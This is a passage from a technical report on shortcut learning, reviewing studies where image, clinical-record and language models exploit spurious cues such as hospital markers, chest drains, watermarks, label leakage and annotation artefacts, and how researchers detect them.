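The metal marker in this report's opening example has a real counterpart in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. On the pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, a score based only on the hospital predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861.

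A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The AUCs within each hospital system explain most of the difference.

| Trained on | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both scored 0.805 and 0.733 within the two hospitals, about the same as the networks trained on each alone. It scored higher on the pooled set, 0.931, because most sick patients in that set came from Mount Sinai and most healthy ones from the NIH. Someone who saw only that score would think pooling had produced a much better detector of pneumonia.

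Pooling doesn't seem to have made the detector worse in Indiana, where the joint network scored highest of the three. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the joint network's score of 0.815 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. These results show that the estimate of how good the network was had been inflated.

The hospitals' patients also differed in age, averaging 63 years at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. Different language programs extracted the labels from radiologists' reports at Mount Sinai and the NIH, while people labeled the X-rays from Indiana. Some of the gap between the pneumonia rates of 34.2% and 1.2% may therefore come from the different labeling methods.

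So Zech and colleagues ran an experiment that controlled the pneumonia rates. They drew 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, its AUC at the original hospitals went up, whichever hospital had more pneumonia, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is much stronger evidence than the original comparison because it isolates the difference in rates.

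A separate network identified the hospital system for 99.95% of NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heat maps showed that the markers for left and right were especially informative, but many other regions of the X-ray also helped identify it as an NIH image, so cropping out the markers would still leave many clues to its source. Networks could also identify which Mount Sinai department had taken an X-ray, so a single hospital can contain several sources with different disease rates.

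### COVID-19 X-rays from separate collections

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built datasets by taking X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of everyone else from another. This is the extreme case of the formula above, where the source alone gives an AUC of 1.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced the approach. They took 408 positive X-rays from an online repository of images from publications and websites, and combined them with 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did very well on new X-rays from the same two sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

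A drop like this can have other causes, and the researchers checked several. Simpler networks showed the same drop. The X-rays in publications might also show more obvious disease than those of ordinary patients, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then altered the suspect features. Swapping the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray shifted the network's prediction toward the collection each marker came from, and the shift was larger than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. These tests show directly that the networks used the markers and the patient's position, but they don't measure how much of the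 total performance each accounts for.

Taking the positive and negative X-rays from the same region did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second set of networks on the Spanish data alone. The negatives came from one hospital in Valencia, and the positives came from several hospitals in the same regional system at a different time. These networks also did well on new X-rays from their own sources and poorly on the American and online collections.

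Testing at another hospital can also miss a shortcut. The difference in patient position between positive and negative X-rays was similar in both datasets, so a network that relied on it would pass the external test. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence, since they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from shared shortcuts.

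Some collections appear to have fewer of these shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks designed to detect particular shortcuts, and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the project that supplied the positive Spanish X-rays for DeGrave and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because a collection without these particular shortcuts can still acquire new ones when someone combines it with another.

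### Diets, copyright tags and watermarks

One way to find unintended features is to train a network to predict something that the image shouldn't reveal. In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from a large osteoarthritis study to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The networks may have relied on signs of where the X-ray was taken, because the study recruited patients at several clinical sites, and both diet and X-ray equipment can differ between sites. Age, sex and build also affect both knees and diet, so some of the signal may come from these traits instead.

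Sometimes the trace of a picture's source is easy to see once someone looks for it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined a classifier trained on PASCAL photographs in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in the corner, and heat maps showed that the classifier relied on the tag to recognise horses. It no longer recognised the horse after the researchers removed the tag, and it classified a picture of a car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto it.

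A similar case went unnoticed in ImageNet for years. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that many training pictures of cardboard cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, naming a carton factory or a person to contact there. None of the carton pictures in the standard test set have one. ResNet-50 classified only 48% of the test cartons correctly, compared with 76% across all classes.

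Li and colleagues then put a transparent watermark on every test picture. ResNet-50's accuracy on cartons rose by 40 percentage points, which is hard to explain unless the network had learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Its accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of the new errors probably didn't come from this shortcut. Some may have occurred because the watermark covered part of the object.

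Larger models trained on more data were also affected, but less. Adding the watermark made versions of CLIP 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons. LAION, which supplied the training data for some of these versions, also contains watermarked carton pictures. But on pictures of other things, the watermark barely changed the probability that CLIP gave to "carton".

### Hospital signatures in pathology models

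Hospitals increasingly build on *foundation models*, large networks that are trained on many images and then adapted to particular tasks. In pathology, these images show stained slices of tissue, which laboratories stain and scan differently. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested ten such models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), comparing how strongly each model's output reflected the tissue's biology and the medical centre. All ten reflected the centre considerably, and only one reflected the biology more strongly than the centre, by a small margin.

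The centre also affected diagnoses. When a classifier built on these models named the wrong type of cancer, it was often because the slice resembled slices of another type from the same centre. Training on a wide range of tissue therefore does not by itself remove the laboratory's signature.

### When another source makes matters worse

Collecting data from more hospitals is the obvious response, and Compton and colleagues tested how well it works. They trained one network on a single hospital's X-rays and another on the same X-rays plus those of a second hospital, then tested both networks on both hospitals. They did this for every ordered pair of the four collections and for nine labels, which made 108 comparisons. They judged each network by its worst-group accuracy, which is its lowest accuracy across four groups (patients with and without the condition at each hospital).

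In 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%), the network trained on X-rays from both hospitals did worse than the one trained on X-rays from only the first, even though the extra data would be expected to help. When the total number of X-rays was kept the same, it did worse in 51%.

Data from a single hospital can't contain a correlation between hospital and disease, but adding a second hospital with a different disease rate creates one. In the worked example, a rule that labels every patient from hospital A "sick" and every patient from hospital B "healthy" is right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong about A's healthy patients and B's sick ones. A network that starts to use this rule should improve on the first two groups and get worse on the other two. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases.

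A simpler effect may also have contributed. Adding a hospital where a disease is rare makes it rarer in the training data overall, so the network may predict "healthy" more often at every hospital. Results did tend to be worst when the added hospital had a much lower rate of the disease. Worst-group accuracy was also generally very low, with a median of 16% for pneumonia, so even a modest shift toward "healthy" could matter. The pattern in the 37 cases fits the hospital rule better, but the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

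Adding data from a second hospital nearly always helped with detecting an enlarged heart but seldom helped with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on clues about the hospital, just as the lake matters less when the bird is easy to see.

Zech and colleagues found that pooling data from different hospitals improved performance, but they measured performance only on the whole pooled set. A network can improve on the whole set while getting worse on its worst group, because the groups in which the hospital correctly predicts the label are usually much larger.

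### Balancing the disease rates

One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match, so that the hospital no longer predicts the disease. In the worked example, hospital B has 20 sick patients and 980 healthy ones. It could keep only about 47 of the healthy patients, which means discarding more than 900 of its 1,000 patients.

In the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital had done harm, balancing helped in 45, and in 33 of those the balanced pair beat the single hospital. In the 61 comparisons where adding the second hospital had not done harm, balancing made the network worse in 26, probably because of the lost data. A balanced pair did worse than a single hospital in 27% of all comparisons, which fell to 16% when Compton and colleagues kept the amount of data equal. Balancing was most useful when the two rates were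 far apart, which is also when it discards the most data. Giving extra weight to the rarer cases would keep all the data, but Compton and colleagues did not try that.

Even when disease rates are matched across hospitals in the training data, a network can make errors if the mix of hospitals later changes. Suppose an X-ray can look hazy either because there is fluid in the lungs or because hospital B has an old machine. If nothing else in the X-ray shows where it came from, the right interpretation of the haze depends on what share of the X-rays come from B, so a network trained on one mix of hospitals will misjudge another. If the X-ray clearly identifies the hospital, the network can allow for the old machine. Compton and colleagues suggest this as one reason why balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), where the network's features identified the hospital 93%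 of the time instead of 99%. This explanation is reasonable, but it requires the mix of hospitals to differ between training and testing.

Balancing also works only for sources that someone has recorded. Matching the disease rates of two hospitals does not balance the departments within each, which may have their own machines and disease rates. And balancing requires both sick and healthy patients from every source. In the early COVID-19 datasets, each source supplied only sick or only healthy patients, so balancing them would have required collecting new X-rays.

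## Features left by diagnosis, treatment and other responses to the label

Even medical images from a single department can contain strong spurious features, because doctors act on what they know or suspect about their patients. A doctor who finds a collapsed lung (a *pneumothorax*) often inserts a tube called a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. A surgeon who suspects melanoma may draw on the skin beside the mole, and the ink appears in photographs of the mole.

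These features are effects of the label, or of somebody's suspicion about it. The hospital in the earlier worked example was a common cause instead:

- common cause: marker ← hospital → disease
- response: disease → diagnosis → drain

The correlation between the marker and the disease disappeared when both hospitals had the same disease rate. Balancing disease rates across hospitals would not remove the correlation between drains and collapsed lungs, because that correlation exists within every hospital that treats the condition.

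An archive contains X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" from both before and after treatment, so a model that relies on chest drains does well on it. But a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department has no drain yet. An i.i.d. test set contains the same mix of patients, so testing on it won't reveal the problem. Testing at another hospital may not help either, because doctors there also use drains.

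### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist looked through its mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labeled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. (A weighted average of the last two would be 0.91, so the three comparisons probably didn't use exactly the same cases.)

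A rule that checked only for drains would detect 80% of the collapsed lungs in this test set but miss every untreated one. The untreated cases matter most because they can be fatal, while treated ones are usually harmless.

When the network predicted a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% of the time in the group without. This comparison is less informative than the AUCs, because even a detector that did not use drains would be right more often in the group with drains if collapsed lungs are more common there.

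The gap in AUC does not prove that the network used the drains either, because doctors often leave small lung collapses undrained, and these are harder to see. Relabeling the subgroups shows where a model fails, but finding out why would require changing the drain in the image without changing the lung.

Relabeling also depends on someone noticing the pattern. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate this by grouping X-rays of collapsed lungs according to the network's internal features, then comparing a group with many errors to a group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, which would have been a strong hint. But on a set of arm and hand X-rays, the same method barely separated the subgroups they already knew about.

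Newer models show a similar gap. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They tested each model on one set in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and on another in which none did. Five scored higher on the set with drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, had done no better than guessing at detecting collapsed lungs in another collection, so its lack of a gap is not a sign of robustness.

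Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They trained simple classifiers on the features at 17 points inside its image network. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 on X-rays with drains and 0.812 on those without.

This small gap is hard to interpret, because Pedersen and colleagues also divided the healthy patients by drain. A score based only on drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in both groups and so would show no gap. Drains were also a weak cue in this test set. According to the labels, 63% of the patients with collapsed lungs had a drain, but so did 46% of the others. Applying the formula for two hospitals to drains gives an AUC of 0.59.

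Those labels are doubtful. A detection program had supplied them for the patients without collapsed lungs, and Pedersen and colleagues found three X-rays labeled "no drain" that clearly showed one. They inspected only a handful of images, too few to estimate an error rate. Reliable drain labels are scarce. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, a 2026 study that uses drains to test a repair method, relied on a drain detector for one of its two datasets. The detector had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the researchers discarded every X-ray with an uncertain prediction.

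### Ink beside a suspicious mole

Ink is much easier to add than a chest drain, so researchers could test its effect directly. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) describes an experiment on a melanoma detector with approval as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 moles and melanomas without ink, then again with marks from a surgical skin pen. They also cropped the pictures to remove the marks. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

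| Version of the pictures | Melanomas found (of 23) | False alarms (of 107 harmless moles) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

Ink more than tripled the false alarms. Both sets showed the same moles, so differences between patients can't explain the increase, though they might explain the result for the drains.

The AUC depends on how the network ranks the pictures. It fell by only 0.047 because the ink raised the scores of both harmless moles and melanomas, which left much of the ranking intact. But the higher scores pushed many harmless moles over the threshold for a diagnosis of melanoma, so reporting only the AUC would have made the problem look minor.

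The cropped pictures produced even fewer false alarms than the pictures without ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the marks. Perhaps it helped by enlarging the mole, as it enlarged the animals in the camera-trap pictures. Comparing the first two rows is therefore the better way to measure the ink's effect.

The researchers suggest that the network learned to associate ink with melanoma because marks were more common in the melanoma pictures it was trained on. This is plausible, since doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, but the experiment tested the network's response to ink, not its training data. If the explanation is right, the ink carries some information about the mole, but it isn't useful to the doctor who drew it because it only reflects what the doctor already suspected.

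### Hip fractures and matched patients

A suspected diagnosis can also leave many faint traces in an image that nobody could easily add or remove. A patient who has fallen and may have broken a hip is likely to go to the emergency department. A doctor there orders an urgent X-ray on that department's scanner, and the choice of scanner affects the whole image.

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, about 3% of which showed fractures. Its models could identify the scanner from the X-ray almost perfectly. They could also predict whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model given the scanner, the priority and other facts about how the hospital had handled the case, but not the X-ray,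 predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the X-ray did not improve this result.

To find out what the image model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues built several test sets from the same 207 X-rays with fractures. They matched each of these with a fracture-free X-ray from a patient who was as similar as possible on certain variables. Matching on the scanner, for example, has the same effect as balancing disease rates between hospitals.

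| Variables matched | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| None (chosen at random) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus the hospital variables | 0.52 |

On the last test set, the model did no better than guessing. Fractures are still visible after matching, so the model must have learned very little about what a fracture looks like. Matching on age and sex alone, a more common precaution, would have revealed almost none of this problem.

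Not all of these variables are responses to a suspected fracture. A fall can cause both the fracture and the urgent order, which makes the fall a confounder. But matching on symptoms also evened out the fracture rates on the two main scanners, which is some evidence that suspicion determined which scanner a patient was sent to. Matching works for both causal structures, so the researchers don't have to separate them.

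The model was also weak. Badgeley and colleagues shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, which may have erased fine cracks in the bone. The training data contained only 572 X-rays with fractures. The experiment therefore shows how well a model can appear to work when it can barely detect fractures, but a better model might not need the other clues.

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on a hip fracture detector that two of them had earlier helped to develop in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 with or without matching. This detector was trained on more fractures and used detailed images of the hip joint, with most of the surroundings cropped out. The researchers had fewer variables to match on, which made the test easier, but the result suggests that a good view of the fracture reduces a model's reliance on shortcuts.

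Relying on these clues can cause problems even if they remain accurate. A doctor who knows about a fall may treat the model's answer as separate evidence, when the model has partly inferred the fall from the X-ray, and so count the same fact twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on both together.

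Like balancing, matching works only on variables that someone has recorded. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025) used a richer source, the discharge summaries from patients' earlier hospital stays, to estimate how likely each patient was to have a condition before the new X-ray. They then paired patients with and without the condition who had similar estimates.

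They also tried a method that keeps all the patients but gives them different weights. If y is the label and c is the estimate from the notes, the weight is

w(y, c) = P(y) / P(y | c)

Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition, but 40% of those with a certain history do. A sick patient with that history gets a weight of 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25, and a healthy one gets 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5. Among 100 such patients, the 40 sick ones now count as 10 and the 60 healthy ones as 90. The weighted rate is 10%, the same as for everyone else, so the history no longer predicts the condition.

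The models did substantially worse on the matched patients and somewhat worse on the weighted ones. One explanation is that they had been inferring the patients' histories from the X-rays. But matching also selects healthy patients who resemble sick ones in their records, and the two groups' X-rays may be harder to tell apart for purely medical reasons. Wang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. A drop in performance on a matched test set is therefore only a warning sign. Steady performance, as with the Australian detector, suggests that a model doesn't rely on the matched variables.

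### Target leakage in hospital records

The same problem occurs in tables of patient data, where it is called *target leakage* or *label leakage* ("target" is another word for the label). *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, defines it as using predictors that are derived from the label or caused by it, and includes treatment decisions as a possible source. A chest drain visible in an image also fits this definition.

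Hospital staff finalise the diagnosis codes used for billing after a patient has left the hospital or died, but many researchers have used these codes to predict what would happen during the same stay. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from the codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also had access to the rest of the patient's record.

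Some of the most informative codes were for cardiac arrest, brain death, palliative care and instructions not to resuscitate. The code for brain death is nearly the same as the label, while palliative care is a response to an expected death. The code for a minor injury to the surface of the eye was also among the most useful for one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may record such injuries mostly when a patient has nothing more urgent wrong, though they didn't test this.

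The test admissions were all later than the training admissions, and no patient appeared in both sets. Neither of these sensible precautions prevents the leak, because staff also finalised the later patients' codes after discharge.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome during the same hospital stay, 37 used diagnosis codes from that stay, despite warnings against this in both databases' documentation. The proportion may be different in studies of private hospital data, for which nobody has done a similar count.

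Researchers can check for this kind of leak by fixing the moment at which the model would make its prediction, then checking whether the hospital would have had each variable by then. Many hospital records flag the conditions that a patient already had on arrival, but selecting codes by this flag can still leak later information, because coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which each item entered the record. For chest X-rays, the equivalent would be to use only images taken before treatment. That would exclude many cases from the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, where only a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test set had no drain.

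## Cues left by people who write examples and questions

When researchers pay people to write training examples, they often give a worker a label first, such as "contradiction", and ask for something that fits it. People tend to settle on a few easy ways of doing this, so their wording can help predict the label. A cue to the label left by the people who wrote or labeled the examples is called an *annotation artefact*.

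### How people write a contradiction

Much of the evidence comes from *natural language inference*. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). SNLI, a collection from Stanford, has about 570,000 such pairs. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote three hypotheses for it, one for each label.

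*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks on a loading dock while talking to two men. The writer put at least three people on the dock in the entailed hypothesis, added that the woman is supporting her family in the neutral one, and wrote that she is not taking money for the sticks in the contradiction. Writers throughout the collection repeatedly drop details to make a hypothesis true, add a purpose or an adjective to make it neutral, and add a negation to make it false.

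Writers can also easily contradict a caption without negation. Most captions describe people doing something, so a writer can say that they are asleep, or mention a cat when the photograph shows a dog, as many do. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that "sleeping" appeared 108 times in SNLI hypotheses, 88% of them in contradictions. "Nobody" appeared 52 times, always in contradictions.

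A hypothesis's length is also a cue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They gave a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with "animals outdoors" in the entailed hypothesis and "to catch a stick" in the neutral one. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment in SNLI, and purpose clauses are typical of neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the sample primed the workers. That seems likely, but they inferred it from the matching words and did not collect new data under different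 instructions.

### Testing a model on half of the input

None of these words is wrong in any one example, so reading examples one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. A *partial-input baseline* does. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Choose a part of the input that should not be enough for the task, such as the hypothesis.
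2. Remove everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on what remains.
4. Score it on the reduced test examples.

The new model is usually compared with a rule that always predicts the most common label. If the hypothesis contained no cue to the label, the model could do no better than that rule.

Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of words occur. It labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3% right. MultiNLI is a later collection with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. On it, the classifier scored 53.9% on the kinds of text it had trained on and 52.3% on other kinds, compared with about 35% for the most common label. The five words most typical of contradiction each appear in at most 3.2% of SNLI's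 contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak cues.

Poliak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote them for a given label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote them for a given label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
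| SPR | Templates filled in from another dataset | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Assertions made from science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Programs generated them | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words in the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |

The model's gains are large when people write examples to fit a given label, but that clearly isn't the only cause of the gains. On the other four datasets, the model gave the most common label every time. These four are also the smallest, with no more than about 10,000 examples each, so the model may have had too little data to learn their cues.

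The gains on SPR and FN+ have different explanations. SPR includes hypotheses about whether something was sentient, and a model can predict that experts are sentient and a campaign isn't. Poliak and colleagues treat this as knowledge about the world, which is less objectionable than a quirk of the data, though the model still doesn't use the premise. In FN+, replacing words often made the sentence ungrammatical, mostly in examples labeled "not entailed". In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labeled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labeled "not entailed".

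### What a high score proves

A high score means that the visible part of the input contains information about the label, but a model given the whole input might not rely on that information.

Gururangan and colleagues looked for such reliance by splitting the test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the artefacts. The gap fits that conclusion, but the hard examples may also be harder in other ways. A model that gave the same answers as the hypothesis-only classifier would also have scored 0% on the hard examples, so the ordinary models must have used the premise a good deal.

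Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) ran a more direct test in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took SNLI examples that a model could solve through cues and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. In one example, the hypothesis was that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and traveling through the Sahara in the new one. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer after the change.

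RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained on SNLI, gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible changes of label. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in only 42%. The average over the six was 73%, compared with 91% on ordinary test examples. The paper's title is right that the model used the premise, but it is slightly too optimistic. The model seems to have trouble recognizing that the new premise supports every word of a hypothesis when the hypothesis contains the kind of added detail that usually means "neutral".

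### What a low score proves

A low score proves even less, because a cue can be invisible in each part of the input and obvious in the whole. Feng and colleagues built an example by adding one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
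| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with each label, so neither sentence by itself helps predict the label. A model that sees both sentences can predict it from the code words alone, without understanding any of the other words.

Real data contains milder versions. A hypothesis-only model built on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 70.1% on SNLI. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, cutting its errors by about 15%. In one example that it newly got right, the hypothesis was that a young boy is crying and the extra word was "camera". Many training captions describe children smiling at cameras, and workers had contradicted those captions by writing that the children were crying.

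### Choosing the missing step in an argument

In some datasets, researchers can remove a cue and measure how well a model performs without it. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, did this with a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

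On a task that involves choosing the right one of two statements, BERT's best result in 20 training runs was 77%, three percentage points below the average for people without training in the task. The score surprised Niven and Kao because the task requires knowledge that the examples don't supply. They found that in 64% of the examples, only one of the two statements contained "not". In those examples, the statement with "not" was right 61% of the time.

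The word "not" is a weak cue by itself. A rule that picks the statement with "not" and otherwise guesses would be right about 57% of the time over the whole dataset, and about 52% on the test set, where the word was less informative. BERT must have used other cues as well. Given only the two statements, without the claim or reason, it still reached 71% in its best run.

Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of each example with the claim negated. When the claim becomes that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the statement that was wrong becomes right. Each statement then appears once as the right answer and once as the wrong one, so its wording alone can't help a model choose. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, the same as random guessing.

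Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. For this model and dataset, the balanced test supports that conclusion well. Their attempt to add up the contributions of the separate parts supports it much less, because it compares the best runs of models whose results varied a lot from run to run. Their results show that a model can score well by using cues even when it can't do the task. But the training set had only 1,210 examples, and the results give little evidence about whether larger models can do the task.

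### Recognising the writer

Each writer also has their own habits, which makes the writer a source just as a hospital is. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, examined three datasets in which a small group of workers had written most of the examples. They first added each writer's ID to the input, and accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could easily be chance.

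A model doesn't need the writer's ID if it can identify the writer from the text. BERT could often identify the five people who wrote the most questions for CommonsenseQA, with scores between 0.76 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It also identified the top contributor to OpenBookQA, who wrote 24% of the questions. On MultiNLI, which had 380 writers, the scores were below 0.5.

Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples by writers who were absent from the training data. For each of five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are rough. The results for the other two datasets were mixed.

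Geva and colleagues tested whether the new writers had just written harder questions. They took the most prolific writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's examples into the training set. Accuracy on the rest of that writer's examples rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be odd if the examples were simply difficult, but hardly changed for MultiNLI. Some of the gain could come from shared subject matter rather than style, since someone who writes hundreds of questions probably returns to the same topics. In either case, a random split puts the same writers in the training and test sets, so it overstates how well the model will do on other people's questions. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test sets.

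### Answering multiple-choice questions without the question

Researchers now test language models largely on multiple-choice questions. The partial-input baseline for these is to show the model the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tried this with four open models on three benchmarks, giving each model a few solved examples in the prompt rather than training new ones. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

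The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations. Llama 2 chose the right option 58.5% of the time without seeing the text that the options were meant to continue. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have revealed which answers were right.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the experiment with twelve newer models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4. All twelve did well above chance on all three benchmarks. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions, where guessing among the usual four options would give 25%. Reasoning before answering helped in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw the question, but in only 15 of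 36 when they didn't.

On ARC and on MMLU, a benchmark of college subjects, most models still scored much higher when they saw the question than when they saw only the answer options. On SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R scored nearly as well from the options alone when they answered without reasoning. Their ordinary scores on that benchmark may therefore reflect little beyond cues in the options, although the gap widened when the models reasoned.

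### A flaw in the data or a good inference

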